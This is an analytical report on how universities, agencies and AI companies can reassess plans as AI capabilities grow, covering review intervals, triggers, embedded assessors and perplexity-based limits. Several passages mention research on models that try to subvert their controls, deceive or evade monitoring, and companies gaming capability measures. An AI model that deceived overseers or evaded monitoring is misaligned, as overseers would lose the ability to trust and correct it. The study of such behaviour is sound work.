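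The two physicists tried out their ideas in their own department in spring 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, in six one-hour sessions held every two weeks. About ten lecturers came to each session, and 19 came to at least one. These figures show that lecturers were interested but don't measure whether students learned more. A quick order from above might not have worked better, since research on earlier reforms found that top-down policies and ready-made materials generally failed to produce lasting change. A university can therefore decide faster and still wait years for lecturers to teach differently.

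### When deliberation protects standards

Universities have principled reasons to change their rules slowly. Aghnia, in *Tempo conflict at the heart of AI in higher education*, argues that fairness needs a proper process, standards need consistency, and people with authority have to be accountable for how they use it. Two students with the same degree should have met roughly the same standard, even if they graduated a year apart. A student accused of cheating with AI should be able to find out what the rule was and challenge the evidence. A hasty policy can lead to wrongful expulsions, which are hard to undo.

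This argument is weaker when the old standard has already stopped working. McIntosh's *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help* gives the example of a university working group that spends 14 months on an assessment policy. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow about fifteenfold in that period. If the university keeps grading take-home essays in the meantime, the marks increasingly depend on which students use AI and how good their tools are, so the delay protects a standard that no longer measures what it used to.

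Staff also start using AI tools without waiting for the committee. McIntosh cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 US higher education staff by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology. Ninety-four percent used AI tools for work, 56 percent used tools their institution had not provided, and 46 percent did not know of any policy on such use. Among executives, 38 percent did not know of one. Some of those institutions may have had a policy, but a policy does little to make practice consistent if staff have not heard of it.

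Aghnia also points out that slow change tends to protect people whom established courses and hierarchies already favour, while fast change favours departments with money and students who are good with technology. Aghnia co-founded a college designed around AI and so has an interest in criticising older universities, but this point applies to fast change as well as slow.

A university can make some changes faster than others. It could move next term's essay into a supervised room, a change it can reverse a term later, and still spend a year deciding what its degrees should certify. The case for deliberation is strongest for the decision about degrees and for any penalty that follows a student for life. It is weak for moving the essay, where a year's delay means another year of unreliable marks.

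## Proposals for reassessment triggered by evidence

A university might sensibly review its essay rules every term and its degree standards every few years. The right interval depends on how much time and money a review takes and how fast the plan goes out of date.

### How often to review a plan

Suppose each revision costs *c*. Just after a revision the plan fits the world and loses nothing, but the monthly loss then grows by *k* every month, so after *t* months it is *kt*. Over an interval of *T* months, the losses add up to *kT*²/2, the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *kT*. Adding the cost of the revision and dividing by *T* gives the average cost per month:

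*c/T* + *kT*/2

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and rare ones make the second term large. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c/T*² + *k*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c/k*)

If *c* is $72,000 and *k* is $1,000, the cheapest interval is √144, or 12 months. If the loss grows four times as fast, the cheapest interval is 6 months, and an institution that kept its annual review would pay an average of $30,000 a month instead of $24,000. These figures are only illustrative, since hardly any institution knows its own *c* and *k*, but it doesn't need exact values. In the first case, reviewing every 9 or 15 months instead of every 12 costs at most about 4 percent more.

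| Case | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|
| *c* = 72, *k* = 1 | 12 months |
| The loss grows four times as fast | 6 months |
| The loss rises in step with METR's time horizon | About 7 months |
| Each revision also causes 90 of disruption | 18 months |

In the third row, the loss is proportional to the rise in the time horizon since the last revision, rather than growing in a straight line. The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the loss starts out growing by 1 a month, as in the first row. Reviewing annually would then cost about a third more than reviewing at the best interval. *k* can also rise from one cycle to the next. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined in April 2026.

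The last row covers the harm caused by instability. Staff retrain, suppliers rewrite contracts, and people who expect another change stop taking the current plan seriously. These effects are easy to leave out because they do not appear in the budget for the review.

The formula also leaves out revision lag. If a new plan rests on evidence that is *L* months old when it takes effect, it starts with a loss of *kL* a month, and the average cost rises by *kL* however often the institution reviews its plan. The pensions agency's evidence was nine months old, which would add 9 a month to the 12 in the first row.

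A fixed schedule also leads to unnecessary revisions. Suppose each revision costs 72, and a capability shift invalidates the plan about once every two years, at an unpredictable time. Annual revisions cost 144 over the two years, and the next one comes six months after the shift on average. If the institution instead checks for a trigger every month, at a cost of 1 per check, it spends 24 on checks and 72 on the one revision it needs, for a total of 96, and it notices the shift after about two weeks. However, staff notice only what someone thought to check for, so an occasional general review is still worthwhile.

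### Sunset clauses and planned adaptation

A review clause requires someone to look at a law again by a certain date. A sunset clause goes further and ends the law on that date unless lawmakers renew it.

American surveillance law shows that a sunset clause can be of little use when lawmakers lack evidence. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wide powers to demand business records and set those powers to expire at the end of 2005. From 2006 a secret court let the National Security Agency use them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the powers in 2006, 2010 and 2011, although many members did not know about the bulk collection. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. The powers next expired in June 2015, and Congress banned the practice within a day.

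*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes a design that tries to supply that evidence. The regulator commits in advance to revising a rule and arranges the research the revision will need. The paper's survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation found few programmes that did both.

The US limits on fine particles in the air come close. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review them every five years. In 1997 the EPA set its first annual limit for the finest particles, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and critics attacked the studies behind it. A large research programme followed, and an independent team reanalysed the disputed data and confirmed the main results. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

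The research worked better than the timetable. The EPA finished reviews of its particle standards in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, an average of more than eight years apart, and it finished some only after campaigners sued. Nothing happened automatically when the agency missed a deadline.

### Signposts and adaptive pathways

At RAND, James Dewar and colleagues developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. It deals with the difficulty that institutions rarely write down what their plans assume. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) sets out five steps, which the pensions agency could follow like this:

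1. List the plan's assumptions, including the ones that seem too obvious to mention.
2. Pick out those that could fail during the plan's life and would break it if they did, such as the assumption that AI cannot do a day's programming.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would warn of a failure. A model that can do half a day's programming would be one.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold. If the plan needs people who understand the old payment code, the agency can pay them to stay.
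5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption to fail, such as signing shorter contracts.

The method is sensible and takes few resources, but the evidence for it is mostly descriptions of its use. It is hard to show that a plan avoided a surprise because of the method.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) added a map of choices in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, which measures could replace it, and how long each replacement would take to build. They then watch for signs that they must start building a replacement.

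The plan to protect London from flooding slightly predates that paper and is the best-known success of the same idea. The government approved the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The Environment Agency monitors indicators such as sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes, and it fully reviews the plan every ten years. The first full review, published in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Officials made this expensive change without waiting for a flood. We don't yet know whether the defences will be built on time, and planners have unusually good warning because the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year.

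The same logic applies to AI, but leaves much less time to respond. A trigger has to fire early enough for the response to be ready before the plan fails. If the plan fails at a time horizon *H*, the response takes *L* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be set at *H*/2^(*L/d*). Suppose a plan fails once models can do 80-hour tasks, and a replacement takes a year. The trigger has to fire at 8 hours if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's newer estimate, but could wait until 24 hours at the older estimate of seven months. A planner who is unsure of the pace must either start early or risk being late.

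### Faster evidence and better scenarios

Some institutions have begun to update their evidence on AI between scheduled editions. The International AI Safety Report published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. It also issued two shorter updates in 2025, one on capabilities in October and one on safeguards in November, because its writers considered a yearly report too slow for the field. With the newer doubling time, models' time horizons grow about tenfold between the two full editions and about fivefold in the eight and a half months before the first update. The updates shorten the first two steps of a revision for any government that reads them. However, governments don't have to respond, and the writers chose when to publish the updates rather than naming in advance what would prompt one.

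The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces a set of scenarios that officials developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. For the first set, officials chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, and experts voted to reduce the remaining 13 to five. The five new scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario.

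In the update, officials kept the uncertainties nearly unchanged, apart from giving job losses their own category, but rewrote all the evidence, which had gone out of date much faster. The Government Office for Science notes that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, and most of that increase came before the update. A department that tested a policy against the original scenarios in 2025 would still have learned something useful about it. Scenarios therefore suit plans that must last for years. They help a department prepare a response, but the department still has to decide what observation would trigger it.

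### Separate triggers for security and jobs

Sarma and colleagues recommend using different evidence for different policies. In their view, security measures should depend on what models can do and whether this changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Policies for workers can wait until effects are visible in the labour market. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of when advanced AI is expected.

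Security warrants different treatment because the first observed effect could be a disaster. Capability has so far been a poor guide to effects on jobs. Time horizons have grown enormously while most firms report no change in employment, so a government that paid for mass retraining whenever a benchmark rose would have wasted a lot of money. But Liu's warehouse example illustrates that work can change a great deal before anyone loses a job, so waiting for employment figures alone could delay reassessment too long. A labour trigger could use earlier signs, such as falling vacancies for junior staff in the most exposed occupations.

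Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit any assumption of slow progress if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if AI is transforming the economy by the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies reassess their use of AI both on a schedule and when specific triggers occur. An agency would monitor how long models can work alone, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in its field. It would sort its uses of AI by type of risk and by how easily it could reverse a mistake. The appearance of a named capability or pattern of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access rules, an independent review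 or a suspension. The agency would also review everything quarterly or twice a year, which would catch changes that nobody had thought to name. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. It also leaves each agency to choose the thresholds, which is the hardest part.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

A government that relies on public information learns of a new AI capability only when a company releases or describes it. Embedded assessors, outside experts who work inside the company, could shorten that delay. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

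A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that control them or their successors. They will look at training, testing and use by OpenAI's staff, and at whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

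NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access.

The assessors' short terms are a limitation, since time horizons more than double in four months at the newer pace and a trigger requires continuous monitoring. Embedded assessors can observe and judge, but no regulator has to answer them within a set time. In American aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules, and the Department of Transportation, which can, has to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days.

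### Deadlines with a default

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, proposes an expert agency with its own funding, specific duties and firm deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules that Congress had already written would take effect automatically, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce them. She also describes a framework by Senator Mark Kelly that would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

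She models the defaults on a hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes in three batches. If the agency missed its deadline for the first or second batch, in 1988 or 1989, companies could still bury the waste under certain conditions. If any standard was missing after May 1990, the law would ban companies from burying that waste at all. The EPA postponed many wastes from the earlier batches but finished by the final deadline.

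The severe default probably worked because it frightened the companies as well as the agency. Chemical manufacturers who might otherwise have lobbied for delay needed the EPA to finish. An AI law could create the same incentive by barring the release of models above a certain capability until the agency had published its standards. If the default were no rule, AI companies would gain from delay. The rush may have led to mistakes, though, because in 1992 a court struck down parts of the last batch of standards.

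### Shared limits measured by perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for industry-wide limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not specify where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

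Their suggested measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

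A limit on perplexity would be better than a limit on training compute, because a company that trains more efficiently can improve its perplexity score without using more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity for this reason. OpenAI also published its own scores back to GPT-3.5, which gave its competitors useful information and makes the proposal more credible.

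Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

The most damaging is that pretraining loss does not register what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on an overall capability score:

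| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the limit would have missed nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Legislators have made a similar mistake. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that laws in several countries assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning. The EU's compute threshold is one example.

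Kaplan's other two points concern how companies would respond. They could adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic also said in its reply that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

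In an independent estimate, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a cap would work harder on everything else. Halving the speed would still be a large effect. If growth in time horizons slowed by the same ratio, their doubling time would return to about seven months.

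Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure. METR's struggle to interpret the evidence at Anthropic suggests that people could dispute the last one for months.

### When nobody can tell whether a trigger has fired

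Even a trigger that sounds concrete can be vague. RAND's "multiweek" software project takes a skilled person at least 80 hours. At the current pace, METR's time horizon would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 80 hours in under six months. One official could then declare that the trigger had been met. Another could reasonably reply that a 50 percent success rate on tidy tasks is not enough, and wait for models that reliably finish such projects in ordinary company code. That could take much longer, based on Naam's figures.

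The best answer is to decide beforehand what happens in case of doubt. OpenAI did this well in August 2026, when it tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, which gained it 25 days. Such a rule will cause more false alarms, so the first response should use few resources and be easy to undo. This approach works for an institution's own plans but less well for limits shared between rivals. Anthropic found in its zone of ambiguity that doubt was enough to change its own safeguards but did not persuade anyone else.

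### Gaming the measure

Once a measurement has consequences, people try to influence it in whichever direction benefits them. An AI company facing a limit wants its model to score badly, while a supplier selling to a government wants its model to score well.

Perplexity also varies for innocent reasons, which makes manipulation hard to prove. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80. The first model has a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, and the second has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but the result would still depend on the choice of test text.

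Several different measures are harder to game than one. If each of three independent tests catches 60 percent of attempts to hide a capability, at least one will catch 94 percent of them. But if each also gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so 14 percent of the time. Real tests overlap, so the gain is smaller. Sarma and colleagues recommend that test-makers outside the AI companies keep some questions secret and keep writing new ones, which would help against both kinds of cheating. None of this would catch a company that hides an entire model, so a limit with serious consequences also needs inspectors who can look inside the company.

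### Triggers with no suitable response

If nobody has prepared a response, a trigger leads only to discussion. Anthropic had not defined most of its higher safety levels when it reached ASL-3, and OpenAI had to write its standard for Critical models while Astra waited. Kornbluh's defaults address this problem best because they take effect even if the people in charge are unprepared or cannot agree.

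A trigger set in advance can work as planned and still lead to the wrong response. Before 2009, Britain signed contracts that guaranteed it pandemic flu vaccine for the whole population once the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The WHO's definition depended on how widely a new virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. In June 2009 it declared a pandemic of swine flu, which turned out to be mild for most people. The declaration activated the contracts as planned, and Britain ended up with tens of millions of doses it did not need. One of its two main contracts had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate to get out of it.

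Nobody in June 2009 could be sure the virus would stay mild, so ordering some vaccine was reasonable. The mistake was leaving no easy way to stop. An institution that writes a default years ahead should therefore use it only to gain time to decide, and should specify in advance what evidence would end the default.

### Rewriting a trigger before it fires

An institution can usually change the rules that bind it, and it is most tempted to do so just before they become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its insider standard eight days before that standard would have applied.

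A waiting period would make triggers harder to loosen. An institution could tighten a trigger immediately but loosen it only after, say, 90 days' public notice. Under this rule, Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, with the old standard applying until then. If the old standard was unworkable, the company would have had to admit publicly that it was not meeting the standard. An outside body could be allowed to waive the notice in an emergency, though it would need to be independent enough to refuse.

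This protection is much weaker against a legislature. The EU's high-risk rules had something like a severe default, since their original start date did not depend on the late standards, but lawmakers postponed that date six days before it arrived. In 1990 the chemical companies could only hope that the EPA would finish in time, because Congress did not move the deadline. A legal trigger can at most make legislators vote openly for a delay. That still helps, because under an ordinary plan the delay would happen without anyone having to defend it.

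### A trigger for the pensions agency

The pensions agency hired sixty contract programmers because it assumed that AI could not finish tasks that take a programmer a day. When it adopted its plan, it could have attached the following trigger to that assumption.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Early warning | When a model on general sale completes half of a set of half-day tasks, staff draft a smaller programme |
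| Observation | A model on general sale completes at least 15 of 30 day-long tasks from the agency's own past work, and then at least 15 of another 30 |
| Judge | The internal audit office, which answers to the board and has no part in running the programme |
| Deadline | The auditors report within 30 days of a major model release, and the board then has 30 days to act |
| Default | If the board does not act, the agency stops signing and renewing programmers' contracts, and one team starts to work with the model |
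| Reversal | Normal contracting resumes if, after three months, that team takes longer than the others on similar tasks, corrections included, or if the model causes a serious payment error |
| Changes to the trigger | The board can tighten it at once but loosen it only after 90 days' notice |

The agency already knows how long its past tasks took, so it does not have to pay anyone to redo them. It keeps the tasks secret so that suppliers cannot prepare for them. The tasks come from the agency's own old code, so a model that does well only on tidy tasks will not set off the trigger.

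Thirty tasks are enough for clear cases. A model that can do 70 percent of such work would get at least 15 right more than 99 percent of the time, while one that can do 30 percent would reach 15 less than 2 percent of the time. But if the agency tests 12 models like the weaker one in a year, it has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It therefore needs the second set of 30, which reduces that chance to well under 1 percent. For a model close to 50 percent, the result is largely luck, but the agency's decision also matters less.

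In the original example, the company released its model in March and the new plan took effect 15 months later. With the trigger, the auditors would report in early April. By early May, either the board would have adopted the plan staff had already drafted, or the default would have started. If the agency had put a three-month break clause in its contracts, the smaller programme could be in force by August, five months after the release.

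The early warning would give the staff time to draft the new plan. A half-day task is one doubling short of a day-long one, so at METR's newer pace they would have between three and four months. If AI improves more slowly on old payment code, as Naam's figures suggest, they would have longer.

False alarms would sometimes trigger the default, and the agency would then lose three months of recruitment and some of one team's time. That is far less than the cost of sixty contracts that run a year too long. To keep the loss this small, the default is limited to a pause and a trial and does not dismiss anyone.

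The trigger covers a single assumption. An AI system might instead learn to maintain the old payment code so cheaply that the agency no longer needed to rewrite it. The auditors' tests would show only that the model was good at programming, and the agency would probably finish the unnecessary system with fewer people. Someone would have to ask at an ordinary annual review whether the agency still needed the rewrite.
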